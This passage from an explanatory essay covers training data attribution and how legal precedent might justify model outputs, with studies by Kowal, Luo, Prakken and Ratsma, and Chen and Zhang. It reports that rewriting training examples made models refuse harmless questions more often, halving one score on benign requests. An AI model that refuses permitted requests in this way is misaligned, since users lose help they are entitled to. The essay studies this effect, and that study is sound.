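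Researchers fine-tuned two models on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained unpleasant opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. They ranked the examples by influence, removed those at one end of the ranking, retrained the models and had a language model score the answers for evil from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the scores. Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model more evil than training on everything. For insecure code, training on the full dataset produced a score of about 1, and training on the selected examples produced scores roughly ten times as high.

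Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. It also separated the examples better than two faster methods that compare the model's activations with the trait. But half the examples in each dataset were deliberately bad, so every method had many to find. Kowal and colleagues therefore also tried the methods on OASST1, a collection of real conversations, only about 2–3% of them toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3.

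The best result on these conversations came from the simplest method, which scores an example by how far its activations point in the direction of the trait. Training on the 5% of examples that this method rated safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction score of 67. The method took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. However, it sometimes failed completely on the dataset of mathematical mistakes. A range of 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 100 also makes the methods hard to tell apart.

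Deleting examples worked much less well for Luo and colleagues, perhaps because their large training mixture was more redundant than the small datasets Kowal and colleagues used. Rewriting them can still have an effect in such a mixture because it adds something new to the data.

Luo and colleagues kept the questions in 1,600 of the 64,000 training examples but replaced each response with one of 80 stock statements that the model could not give a reliable answer. They did this in separate runs for the examples ranked as strengthening the model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions the most, for those ranked as weakening it the most, and for random examples. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each resulting model declined.

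| | No rewriting | Random examples | "Strengthening" examples | "Weakening" examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting influential examples raised the share by 7 to 21 percentage points, compared with 0 to 5 for random examples. Rewriting more examples generally had a larger effect. Rewriting the same examples to encourage an answer had the opposite effect. Influence scores may therefore be a good guide to which examples to rewrite.

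The models also declined more questions that they should have answered. For OLMo2-7B, the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 77% to as low as 68%, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. This side effect was larger when Luo and colleagues used the method to strengthen refusal of harmful requests. Rewriting the "strengthening" examples raised the score on one test of harmful requests from 0.792 to 0.880, but halved the score on a separate test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 0.516 to 0.252.

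The stock statements were crude because they replaced every selected response, even when the question had a good answer. People who read the 1,600 examples might rewrite only those that needed it and cause fewer unnecessary refusals. Luo and colleagues did not test this.

### What developers want

After their ten interviews, Nguyen and colleagues surveyed 31 model developers about what they would need from training data attribution. The developers wanted stable, reliable methods that were flexible enough for testing their own ideas about a fault. They also tended to prefer attribution to groups of training examples rather than to single ones. Neither the interviews nor the survey tested whether such methods would help developers repair a model.

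The preference for groups fits the experimental evidence, because removing one example from a large dataset seldom changes much. Kowal and colleagues used a program to group influential examples by theme. For a model that had given violent advice about revenge, ordinary influence functions highlighted themes such as legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence highlighted crime and conspiracy theories. The second list would give a developer a much better idea of which data to remove. Removing data by theme also changed the model's behavior more when the themes came from Concept Influence.

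A flexible method would also let the developer choose which change to estimate. At the bank, a developer might want to compare the effect of deleting every record whose risk score is 0 with the effect of filling in the missing scores. The usual influence score estimates the effect of slightly changing one record's weight, so it doesn't give the effect of either change.

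## How precedent justifies a legal decision

Even after the bank repairs its network, an officer who refuses applicant 1272 may have to justify the refusal. Courts justify their decisions by citing past cases, and they do more than point out that a past case looks similar.

### What a court does with a past case

In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, courts follow a doctrine called *stare decisis*, Latin for standing by what has been decided. Lower courts must follow the decisions of the courts above them, and most appeal courts must also follow their own.

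According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a precedent is a decision on a disputed point of law. Most cases never become precedents, because the two sides agree about the law and dispute only what happened. In the entry's main example, a trustee manages property for another person, the beneficiary, but wrongly gives it away. The beneficiary sues the recipient to get it back. The recipient did not know the transfer was wrong, and the trustee had the legal power to make it. The court nevertheless rules that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust without paying for it must return it.

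That ruling is the *ratio decidendi*, or ratio, the only part of the decision that binds later courts. Judgments rarely state the ratio in exact words, so later courts have to work it out. In one case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ratio might cover only drinks, everything people consume, or any article that could cause injury if carelessly made. The court's reasoning usually, but not always, indicates how broad the ratio is.

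A court whose case falls within the ratio of a binding precedent can respond in up to three ways:

- **Following** means deciding the same way.
- **Distinguishing** means declining to follow the precedent because of a relevant difference. For example, a later recipient of trust property might also have paid nothing, but have used the property as security for a loan. The court could let that person keep it.
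- **Overruling** means declaring that the earlier court got the law wrong, which ends the precedent's binding force. Only some courts can do this.

When a court distinguishes a precedent, its new ruling must keep every condition in the old ratio, add at least one more, and still produce the old result in the old case. Within those limits, even a lower court can distinguish a decision it has no power to overrule.

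### Binding and persuading

*Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* (Schauer, 2007) argues that cognitive scientists are mistaken when they describe precedent as reasoning by analogy, as they often do. A lawyer using an analogy picks one past case from many candidates because it helps to find the best decision now, whereas a precedent binds a judge even if they think the earlier decision was wrong.

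Few people treat their own past choices this way. Someone who regrets last year's decision is free to decide differently this year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with two kinds of authority. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which someone made it are a good reason to believe it was correct. An experienced colleague's past loan decisions have this kind of authority, but they lose it once it is clear that the colleague was mistaken. A precedent has practical authority, because the court's decision itself becomes part of the law.

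Analogies also vary in strength, whereas a court must follow a precedent that it can neither distinguish nor overrule. If people can lawfully consent to a tattoo, that is a strong argument that they can consent to decorative branding. Boxing is a much weaker analogy for sadomasochistic injury, although both involve deliberate harm. Whether two things are analogous at all depends on the legal question. A knife resembles a gun if the question is about weapons and a teaspoon if it is about cutlery.

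A court can also refuse to extend a decision it finds unpersuasive. The common law once held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. By the twentieth century, people increasingly found this rule objectionable, and no one suggested extending it to unmarried couples who lived together.

### Rules or reasons

In 1949 the American legal scholar Edward Levi described legal reasoning as reasoning by example. A court notices that a new case resembles an old one, states the rule behind the old one and applies it to the new one. In Levi's view the rule changes as courts apply it. He gave the example of manufacturers' liability to people who had not bought directly from them. American courts first imposed it for "inherently dangerous" things, such as mislabelled poison, and by 1916 had extended it to a car with a defective wheel.

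Any two cases resemble each other in some way, so a court can't choose which past case to use by resemblance alone. *Bad beginnings* (Alexander, 1996) calls analogical reasoning in law a fantasy and argues that lawyers reason in other ways. A common reply is that the justification for the earlier decision determines which similarities matter. To decide whether branding is like tattooing, a court asks why the law lets people consent to tattoos. This reply preserves a role for analogy but somewhat weakens Levi's account, because the resemblance then only helps the court find a reason, and the reason justifies the decision.

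Levi's account of changing rules also raises the question of how a rule can constrain judges who are free to remake it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, building on work by A. W. B. Simpson, answered that judges are not entirely free to remake a rule, because they have to respect the two limits on distinguishing.

Schauer sees constraint as the whole point of precedent, and he thinks a past decision works much as a rule does. This raises the question of why a judge should ever repeat a mistake. Fairness is a weak reason, because one person's undeserved luck doesn't justify giving the next person the same. People's expectations are also a weak reason, because people are entitled to expect courts to follow past decisions only if courts already have good reason to do so. Predictability is a better reason. Judges make mistakes and disagree, and people can plan their lives more easily if they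 can tell what a court is likely to decide. But predictability supports only a moderate doctrine, in which courts sometimes abandon a decision that has turned out to be clearly bad.

The main objection to treating precedents as rules is that courts can distinguish them. If a lower court can add exceptions to a higher court's rule, the rule does not seem very binding. Schauer replies that there is a presumption against distinguishing, so a court needs a strong reason to do it, just as it would to make an exception to a statute. Grant Lamond objects in his Stanford entry that courts do not generally behave as if there were such a presumption. Lamond has a rival theory, so his entry may not be a neutral assessment of Schauer's.

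Lamond (2005) argues in *Do precedents create rules?* that a precedent creates a special kind of reason instead of a rule. The earlier court weighed everything in the case before it and concluded that the facts in its ratio outweighed whatever favoured the other side. Later courts have to treat that conclusion as correct. They may decide differently if a new fact changes the balance, which explains why distinguishing is so common. But they can't justify a different decision with a fact that the earlier court already weighed. In the trust example, a later court can't let a recipient keep the property merely because the recipient acted in good faith, since the first recipient did too.

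A judge who thinks the precedent was wrong might still try to avoid following it by pointing to a trivial difference, for example that the property in the first case was jewellery and in the second is land. Lamond answers that a difference can justify departing from the precedent only if it makes the argument against the earlier result stronger than it was on the original facts. If land raises no special considerations, the judge has to follow the precedent. This answer works only if judges can compare the strength of reasons across cases, and Alexander doubts that they generally can.

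### Horty's reason model

In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, the philosopher John Horty (2011) turned Lamond's proposal into a formal model to explain how decisions in particular cases constrain later courts but still leave them some freedom. The model describes each case as a set of factors, which are legally relevant facts that favour one side. It also records who won and the court's reason, which consists of the factors favouring the winner that the court considered sufficient to outweigh all those favouring the loser.

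Suppose that a past case had factors p1 and p2 for the claimant and d1 for the defendant, and that the claimant won because of p1. The decision ranks p1 above d1:

{d1} < {p1}

A later court may decide as it likes, as long as its decision does not contradict this ranking or a ranking from any other precedent. It must also give a reason, and its decision adds a new ranking to the list.

An older and simpler approach, the result model, does not use the court's reason. A precedent binds only if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side as the old one. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes the strict model, in which a precedent binds whenever its reason applies, whatever else is true of the new case. To compare these conditions, let P and D be the claimant's and defendant's factors in a past case that the claimant won, R the court's reason,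 and P′ and D′ the claimant's and defendant's factors in the new case. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in".

- Result model: the claimant must win if P ⊆ P′ and D′ ⊆ D.
- Reason model: the claimant must win if R ⊆ P′ and D′ ⊆ D.
- Strict model: the claimant must win if R ⊆ P′.

The table applies them to four new cases.

| Factors in the new case | Result model | Reason model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|---|
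| p1, p2, p3, d1 | Claimant must win | Claimant must win | Claimant must win |
| p1, p2, d1, d2 | Court may choose | Court may choose | Claimant must win |
| p1, d1 | Court may choose | Claimant must win | Claimant must win |
| p2, d1 | Court may choose | Court may choose | Court may choose |

In a case with p1, p2, p3 and d1, the claimant has everything the earlier claimant had and more, while the defendant has nothing new. The court could rule for the defendant only by citing d1, which would rank d1 above p1 and contradict the precedent. Lawyers call this an *a fortiori* argument.

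In the case with p1, p2, d1 and d2, the court can distinguish the precedent by citing d2, since no court has yet ranked d2 against the claimant's factors. Citing d1 alone isn't enough because, as Lamond points out, a court can't distinguish a precedent on facts that the earlier court already weighed. If the court finds for the defendant because of d2, it ranks d2 above p1 and p2 together. Later courts must then find for the defendant in a case with only p1, p2 and d2, so the court has made new law without overturning the earlier decision.

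The result and reason models give different answers in the case with only p1 and d1. Without p2, the case is weaker for the claimant than the precedent was, so under the result model the court is free to decide either way. But the earlier court held that p1 was enough to outweigh d1, so under the reason model the court must find for the claimant. If the earlier court had relied on p1 and p2 together, neither model would bind the later court. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) therefore treats the result model as a special kind of reason model, in which the reason always includes every factor on the winning side.

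The reason model also helps explain the two limits on distinguishing, which might otherwise seem arbitrary. Horty proved in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that a court that narrows old rules within Raz's limits can reach exactly the same decisions as one that respects the ranking of reasons. Horty (2025) also considers the ranking a sensible way to combine the values of many judges, since each judge adds to it where earlier decisions left a question open and accepts it elsewhere.

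One objection is that the model depends on a reason that judgments often leave unclear. If a later court can read the precedent as relying on p1 and p2 together, the precedent does not bind it in the case with only p1 and d1. But the reason can include only factors that the earlier claimant had, so however the court reads it, the claimant must still win with p1, p2, p3 and d1. The result model therefore gives the least that a precedent can require, and how much more the precedent requires depends on how clearly the judgment states its reason.

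### Programs that argue from cases

Computer scientists used factors to represent cases well before Horty's model. In the 1980s, Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built HYPO, a program that constructed arguments about American trade secret law from past cases. In the 1990s, Vincent Aleven and Ashley developed it into CATO, which taught law students to argue this way. According to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021), CATO has 13 factors for each side, such as "the claimant took security measures" and "the claimant disclosed the secret to outsiders".

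Bench-Capon illustrates the method with these three cases.

| Case | For the claimant | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | Security measures, deception | Disclosed to outsiders, available elsewhere | Claimant |
| NoMeasures | Bribery | Disclosed to outsiders, available elsewhere | Defendant |
| Bribed (new) | Security measures, bribery | Disclosed to outsiders, could be reverse-engineered | Undecided |

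Neither past case binds the court under the result or reason model, because each side has something in the new case that it lacked in the case it lost. The two sides therefore have to argue, which they do in three steps:

1. The claimant cites the past win that shares the most factors with the new case. This is Deceived, which shares the security measures and the disclosure.
2. The defendant distinguishes Deceived, because the new case involves no deception and the secret could be reverse-engineered, meaning that a competitor could work it out from the product. The defendant also cites NoMeasures as a counterexample, since it shares just as many factors.
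3. The claimant replies that bribery is as improper as deception, and that the secret in Deceived had a similar weakness because it was available elsewhere. NoMeasures is different because that claimant took no security measures.

The claimant's reply about bribery is called downplaying a distinction. CATO arranges its factors in a hierarchy to determine when this is allowed. One factor can replace or cancel another only if both fall under the same broader heading, as bribery and deception both fall under "improper means". The reply is more persuasive when the shared heading is closer to the two factors in the hierarchy.

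A later system based on the same steps listed every reply that its definitions allowed, including implausible ones. For instance, the claimant could argue that the missing deception didn't matter because the secret in Deceived had been available elsewhere. Those two facts concern different issues, and the reader has to work out which replies make sense. Bench-Capon proposes organising the argument by issue, such as whether the information was a secret and whether the defendant obtained it improperly. If no one disputes that bribery is improper, the argument omits the difference between bribery and deception.

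Dividing cases by issue also makes more precedents usable. In the real case *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), an Alabama court protected the recipe for Lynchburg Lemonade, a drink, although the defendants argued that others could easily duplicate it. The dispute was about a breach of confidence, not bribery, but the part about secrecy still helps the claimant in Bribed. The cases still differ because Mason's recipe was for a unique product, and under the result model this is enough to distinguish them. But the court did not rely on uniqueness when it dealt with duplication, so Bench-Capon concludes that under the reason model, security measures alone outweigh the risk of reverse-engineering, which matches the earlier example with only p1 and d1.

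CATO can compare cases only after someone has decided which factors each case contains. That decision is often the hardest part of the dispute, and a lawyer who describes the facts differently will get different arguments from the program.

### When precedents conflict

Horty's models assume that past decisions are consistent, but real courts sometimes contradict earlier decisions. To deal with this, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, add which court decided each case and when. They base their example on the civil courts of England and Wales, where the Supreme Court sits above the Court of Appeal, which sits above the High Court. The table shows a shortened version of the example, in which a, b and c favour the claimant and x and y favour the defendant. The result model determines which past cases are relevant.

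| Order | Court | Factors | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supreme Court | a, x, y | Claimant |
| 2 | Supreme Court | a, c, x, y | Defendant |
| 3 | Court of Appeal | a, x, y | Claimant |
| 4 | Court of Appeal | a, b, x | Defendant |
| New | High Court | a, b, x, y | Undecided |

Cases 1 and 3 support the claimant, because the new case has the same factors plus b. Case 4 supports the defendant, because the new case has the same factors plus y. Case 2 does not apply, because the new case has b instead of c for the claimant.

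Case 1 is no longer a precedent, because the Supreme Court overruled it in case 2. The Court of Appeal decided case 3 wrongly. It should have followed case 2, in which the claimant had lost with an even stronger argument. Lawyers call a decision *per incuriam* when it overlooks a binding authority. The Court of Appeal may disregard its own *per incuriam* decisions, so it was free to go the other way in case 4. Di Florio and colleagues assume that a lower court is bound even by a higher court's mistakes, so the High Court could not disregard such a decision.

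The High Court therefore faces two conflicting binding precedents. Di Florio and colleagues resolve the conflict with a principle that American courts use, following the most recent decision of the highest court. Cases 3 and 4 come from the same court and case 4 is later, so the defendant wins. In an earlier model by Gabriel Broughton, a single decision that violated a higher court's precedent would have prevented the past cases from settling any new case.

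The principle gives a single answer as long as the court can order the relevant decisions by date. Di Florio and colleagues allow for decisions made on the same day or in the same week, when neither court could have read the other's reasons. If two such decisions conflict and no higher or later decision resolves the conflict, the precedents support both outcomes, and the judge must choose between them on other grounds.

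## Training examples as precedents for a model's decisions

If courts can justify their rulings by citing past cases, a bank might hope to justify its network's output of "Bad" for applicant 1272 by citing training examples. The argument would go like this:

1. An outsider can check a decision by comparing it with decided cases.
2. Training examples are the model's decided cases.
3. The model treats relevantly similar cases alike.
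4. Citing similar training examples can therefore justify the model's output.

Several researchers compare training examples to legal precedents. Caputo (2026) writes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that training data guide an AI model as precedent guides a judge. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues say in *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* that courts and machine-learning systems must both follow their precedents as closely as possible.

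### Labels without reasons

An outsider can check a court's ruling because the judgment sets out the facts, the result and usually the reason. The bank's record of a past borrower has 23 facts and a label, but no reason. If a borrower with heavy debts and a short credit history was labeled "Bad", the record doesn't show which of the two explains the label, or whether the cause was a lost job that no credit report mentions. Without that reason, the officer can't tell which similarities to look for in the next applicant.

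Precedents can constrain later decisions even without stated reasons. Under the result model, a precedent applies whenever the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, chose this model because training examples fit it readily, whereas they don't readily fit the reason model. But someone still has to specify which outcome each fact favours, for example that a higher risk score favours "Good", and this takes a judgement about lending that the labels alone don't supply.

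It is also doubtful that training examples are decided cases. The label "Bad" records that a borrower fell behind, which is an event, not a decision. The label is evidence about lending, and it loses its value once someone discovers it is wrong. A court may have to follow a mistaken precedent, but a developer who finds a mislabelled record should correct it. The comparison with precedent works better when the labels are judgements, such as a moderator's decision to remove a comment.

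The bank could instead cite the network's past outputs, as the IBM tutorial does. Those are at least the network's decisions, but they show only that it has been consistent. If it had wrongly classed a thousand applicants with missing risk scores as "Bad", the bank could defend any one of those outputs by citing the others.

These objections don't defeat a more modest version of the argument, that past borrowers' records are simply evidence about a new applicant. But evidence, unlike legal precedent, doesn't oblige anyone to decide similar cases the same way.

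### An argument between two sides

Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, turned the way lawyers cite and distinguish cases into a method for examining a model's output. It needs the training records with their labels, the direction in which each fact points, and the output itself, but no access to the inside of the model. One side defends the output and the other attacks it:

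1. The defender cites a training case with the same label as the output and as few relevant differences as possible. A difference is relevant only if it makes the output harder to support than it was in the past case.
2. The attacker points out those differences, or cites a training case with the opposite label.
3. The defender replies that other facts in the new case compensate for the differences.
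4. The defender answers an opposing case by adjusting the cited case in line with those replies, until no relevant difference is left.

When there are no relevant differences to begin with, the past case forces the output. In symbols, a past case G with label s forces the same label for a new case F if

G(d) ≤ₛ F(d) for every fact d

where G(d) and F(d) are the values of fact d in the two cases, and v ≤ₛ w means that the value w favours s at least as strongly as v does.

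The two past applicants shown for applicant 1272 illustrate the difference. Suppose that both did fall behind and that only the five facts in the earlier table count. Applicant 1272 is at least as risky as the first past applicant on all five, so that precedent forces a decision of "Bad" and the attacker can't distinguish it from applicant 1272's case.

The second past applicant is much easier to distinguish. Applicant 1272 has a higher risk score (65 against 61), more satisfactory accounts (17 against 5) and far less revolving debt (57% of the limit against 232%), and looks riskier only in recent inquiries (five against one). The defender would have to argue that four extra inquiries outweigh these three advantages. Most loan officers would probably reject that argument, although the two records might have looked similar enough side by side.

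Prakken and Ratsma proved that the defender can win for any output, provided that some training case with the same label is at all comparable, so a win should not impress an overseer. The rules let the defender reply that a difference doesn't matter, without pointing to anything that compensates for it. Prakken and Ratsma admit that this is a weak justification, but it at least shows the overseer that accepting the output would contradict the past cases. The method's value lies in the assumptions it exposes, which the overseer still has to judge.

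The method also does not reveal how the model reached its output. Prakken and Ratsma say their explanation can "fully deviate" from the way the model works. Cynthia Rudin, a critic of explanations for opaque models, objects that a separate and less accurate explanation system may distract people from correct predictions. She recommends building readable models for important decisions instead. Prakken and Ratsma reply that their method makes no competing predictions and only lists what someone would have to accept to justify the model's. That answers part of the objection, but people can still reject a correct output because the argument for it looks weak.

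### Records that contradict each other

It helps a model treat similar cases alike if similar cases in its training data have the same outcome. Prakken and Ratsma tested for this consistency in descriptions of 8,124 mushrooms (edible or poisonous), 7,032 customers of a telephone company (stayed or left) and 500 applicants to master's programmes (likely to be admitted or refused). They used each fact's correlation with the outcome to decide which outcome it favoured, then treated each record in turn as the new case and the rest as precedents.

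| | Mushrooms | Customers | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other records force the true outcome | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| Other records force the opposite outcome | 1.2% | 51.6% | 20.2% |
| Records to remove to end all contradictions | 0.3% | 11.4% | 3.2% |

Precedents can force both outcomes for the same customer, so the first two rows add up to more than 100%. For more than half of the customers, another customer had at least as much reason to make the same choice but made the opposite one. For example, one customer left, while another with at least as much reason to leave stayed. For most of these customers, a lawyer could therefore defend a false statement about them with a precedent that nobody could distinguish from their case.

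A model's actual errors are even easier to defend with precedents. When Prakken and Ratsma used the predictions of trained models, they found a precedent of this kind for 96.9% of the correct predictions about customers and 93.5% of the wrong ones. For applicants, they found one for 95.1% of the correct predictions and 68.8% of the wrong ones. Errors probably have precedents because models make their mistakes on unusual cases, such as a customer who stays despite looking exactly like those who leave. The records that led to the error can then be used to justify it, much as pictures of the wrong species were in the bird experiments.

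A model trained on contradictory records can't follow all of them, so it is not bound by the cases someone cites to justify its decision. Courts also contradict themselves, but they have rules about which decision prevails. Training has no such rules and usually produces whatever behavior reduces the total error.

Contradictions between precedents could still be useful to an overseer. The model of customers was more accurate where the precedents agreed, with an F1 score of 0.89 compared with 0.72 where they conflicted. (F1 combines two measures of accuracy, and 1 is perfect.) Warning overseers that the precedents conflict could therefore help them decide when to look more closely. This might work less well in practice, because Prakken and Ratsma sorted the customers using their known outcomes, which an overseer would not have.

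Some of the contradictions may come from the method rather than the records. The method assumes that each fact supports the same outcome regardless of the other facts. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* gives a counterexample from earlier work, in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging but together might be a reason to go. The method also can't represent a fact like blood pressure, where both high and low values suggest disease.

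The same paper examines records from COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Van Woerkom and colleagues looked for landmark cases, whose outcomes no other case forces. A fairly small number of these landmarks forced the outcomes of almost all the other cases. This is encouraging for oversight because people could check the landmarks by hand even when they can't check thousands of records. A wrong label on a landmark would also do unusual damage, so it makes sense to check those labels first.

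### Whether legal models rely on the cases judges cite

Even with consistent records, cases can be similar inside a network without being similar in the ways that matter. Law offers a good test because judges write down which past cases they consider relevant. In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) trained small language models to read the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predict which articles of law the court would find breached. They then used Koh and Liang's influence functions to estimate how much each of more than 8,000 training cases affected each prediction, and compared these estimates with the precedents the judges cited.

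They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. They used a narrow list of precedents, with only the past cases that the judge cited, and a broad list, with every past case that concerned the same alleged breaches. They also separated applied precedents, which had the same outcome as the new case, from distinguished ones, which had a different outcome.

The strongest correlation was 0.18, for broad-list applied precedents in which the court had found a breach. For precedents that judges cited, the correlation never exceeded 0.013. Correlations for distinguished precedents ranged from −0.026 to 0.020. Agreement with judges did not increase with model accuracy. The most accurate model had an overall correlation of 0.085, compared with 0.137 for the least accurate.

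The correlations for cited cases understate how well the model's rankings match judges' citations, because judges cite very few of the available cases and a ranking of thousands can't correlate strongly with such a short list. If a judge cited three cases out of 8,000, a model that ranked exactly those three at the top would still score only about 0.03. The low figures for distinguished cases on the broad list are harder to explain this way, since there were more than 84,000 pairs of that kind. Valvoda and Cotterell report the same trends with a second measure, based on how well the scores retrieve precedents.

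Wrong predictions explain little of the disagreement. When Valvoda and Cotterell looked only at correct predictions, the best overall correlation rose slightly, from 0.157 to 0.183. Models that predicted the wrong outcome might still have relied on sensible precedents for it, so they also compared the influence scores with the precedents that would support whatever the model had predicted. The correlation fell to 0.032 or less.

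The models are small and old by current standards, and influence functions are only approximate. The court also wrote its summaries of the facts after deciding the case, so they may contain hints that let a model predict the outcome without legal reasoning. A newer model trained on the lawyers' briefs might behave differently. But for these models, a lawyer justifying a prediction and a developer explaining it would mostly need different cases.

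### Choosing which cases to show

Whoever picks the examples can also influence what people conclude from them, even if every label is correct. Lawyers know this from strategic litigation, where campaigners bring a carefully chosen case to change the law for others. *Brown v. Board of Education* was about segregated schools, but the lawyers designed it to undermine racial segregation far beyond schools.

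*A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple mathematical model of this. A high court decides every case by a fixed rule. A lower court doesn't know the rule and infers one from the high court's decisions. A litigator who knows how both courts work chooses which cases to bring, but can't influence how the high court decides them.

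Suppose each case has a single score for the harm done, and the high court awards compensation when the score is 50 or more. The lower court copies the decision in the precedent with the nearest score. A litigator who wants compensation for everyone above 30 brings two cases, with scores of 9 and 51. The high court rejects the first and accepts the second. The litigator needs the loss as well as the win, because the midpoint between the two scores is 30. The lower court now compensates people with scores between 30 and 50, whom the high court would have turned away.

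Dutz and colleagues proved that losing a case can be extremely useful to a litigator, and that choosing the most helpful case at each step can cause errors that no later case can undo. They also studied cases with many facts, where both courts decide by comparing a weighted sum of the facts with a cut-off, and the lower court puts its boundary midway between the closest opposing precedents. In that setting, a litigator who can bring any imaginable case needs only two to teach the lower court any achievable rule.

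The same trick would mislead a loan officer. Suppose borrowers generally fall behind when they use more than 50% of their available credit. A bank shows the officer one past borrower who used 48% and repaid, and another who used 90% and fell behind. Both examples are true, but applicant 1272, at 57%, looks much more like the first borrower, so the officer will probably wrongly conclude that the applicant will repay.

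People don't copy the nearest case as mechanically as the lower court does, and Dutz and colleagues warn that we may learn nothing about real courts from such a simple model. Still, the model suggests that precedents close to the true boundary help defend against manipulation, because the litigator can't teach a rule that contradicts them. An officer who also saw borrowers at 49% and 51% would be much harder to mislead.

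A bank could also fix the method for selecting examples before anyone sees the output. Prakken and Ratsma's original rule for the best precedent leaves an average of 82 equally good precedents for each mushroom, 77 for each customer and 106 for each applicant. *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* proposes a stricter rule that first minimises the number of facts on which the new case is weaker, then maximises the number on which the two cases match. This cut the averages to 5.6, 2.1 and 2.6. Van Woerkom and colleagues call their rule somewhat ad hoc, but even an arbitrary rule stops people from choosing whichever case suits them. It would also help to let a second person cite cases against the output, if that person can search all the records.

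### Agreeing on the cases beforehand

All of these defences concern citing cases after the model has produced its output. A bank could instead agree on a set of past cases first and require decisions to follow them. This is closer to what courts do, because the precedents then limit the decision.

Some classifiers decide by comparing a new case with past ones. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2023) tests a program that starts from a default answer, which past cases can overturn unless other past cases overturn them in turn. For example, the default might be that a defendant will reoffend. A past defendant who had few earlier offences and did not reoffend overturns this default for anyone else with few earlier offences. But if the new defendant is also under 21, a second past defendant who had few earlier offences, was under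 21 and did reoffend overturns the first case, and the program predicts that the new defendant will reoffend. The cases the program displays are therefore the ones it used to reach its answer.

On the COMPAS records, the program was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a decision tree, an ordinary readable model that reaches a decision through a series of questions. On invented applications for a welfare benefit, both were right more than 99% of the time. Following past cases reduced accuracy little, if at all, in these tests. However, the program did best when Paulino-Passos and Toni merged past cases that looked identical and kept only the majority outcome. Even a faithful explanation of the program's decision may not be a good reason to detain someone, since the program misjudges roughly one defendant in three.

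A bank that wants to keep its network could use agreed cases as a check. If the agreed cases require "Good" but the network outputs "Bad", an officer would review the application. The agreed cases will always leave some applications undecided. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* proves this for defendants described by age and number of earlier offences. No finite set of past cases can settle the outcome for someone older than every past defendant judged high-risk and with more earlier offences than every past defendant judged low-risk. Officers would have to decide such cases themselves, as judges do when no precedent applies.

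Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether following precedents works better than following written rules. They recruited 35 members of three communities on Reddit, a discussion website, to decide whether moderators should keep or remove comments. Another 60 people rated how toxic social media posts were, from 1 to 5. The procedure had three steps:

1. A program retrieved the 15 past cases whose text was most similar to the new one.
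2. The participant marked each as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. The program derived the decision from the decisions in the chosen precedents.

Language models also carried out the second step, judging each past case separately. For comparison, people and language models made other decisions using the community's guidelines or written instructions for rating toxicity. A decision counted as accurate if it matched the community's or group's actual decision. The table shows how many percentage points precedents added to accuracy compared with rules.

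| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who had seen toxic posts | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Raters who had also been targets | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| Reddit: Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| Reddit: Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | +3.3 | +10.6 |

All the differences except those in the last row were statistically significant. The results for people are less certain, since three of the four significant differences would no longer be significant after a strict correction for five comparisons. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents helped less in the last community because its moderators tolerate so much that unclear cases matter less.

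Participants also gave their own decision after reviewing the precedents, which they were free to ignore. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules. The same people had looked at the same cases, but the benefit appeared only when the precedents were binding, so an overseer who can ignore past cases may gain little from reading them. AmItheAsshole showed the reverse pattern, with free decisions 20 points more accurate than decisions based on rules. The accuracy measure also favours binding precedents, because copying a group's past decisions is a good way to predict its other decisions. If the moderators had been unfair to newcomers, the procedure would have reproduced the unfairness and still scored well.

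Caputo would extend this approach to AI models in general. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that judges and AI models face the same problem of applying general rules to situations nobody foresaw. It draws on Ronald Dworkin, who thought judges should interpret the law in light of principles, and Cass Sunstein, who describes legal reasoning as analogy. Developers already train some models to follow written principles, a method called Constitutional AI. Caputo wants developers to combine such principles with decided cases, as courts do, to clarify what the principles mean. Caputo has since begun working with the University of Washington group behind *Case Law Grounding*.

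The comparison is weaker for most of a language model's training data. A children's story, for example, is not a decision, and nobody with authority included it to guide later decisions. Judges publish reasons that other people can challenge, and a losing party can often appeal. A model learns statistical patterns, and nothing obliges it to follow a particular example, even if its developers could find the relevant one. Schauer treats constraint as central to precedent, so on his account training data of this kind are not precedents.

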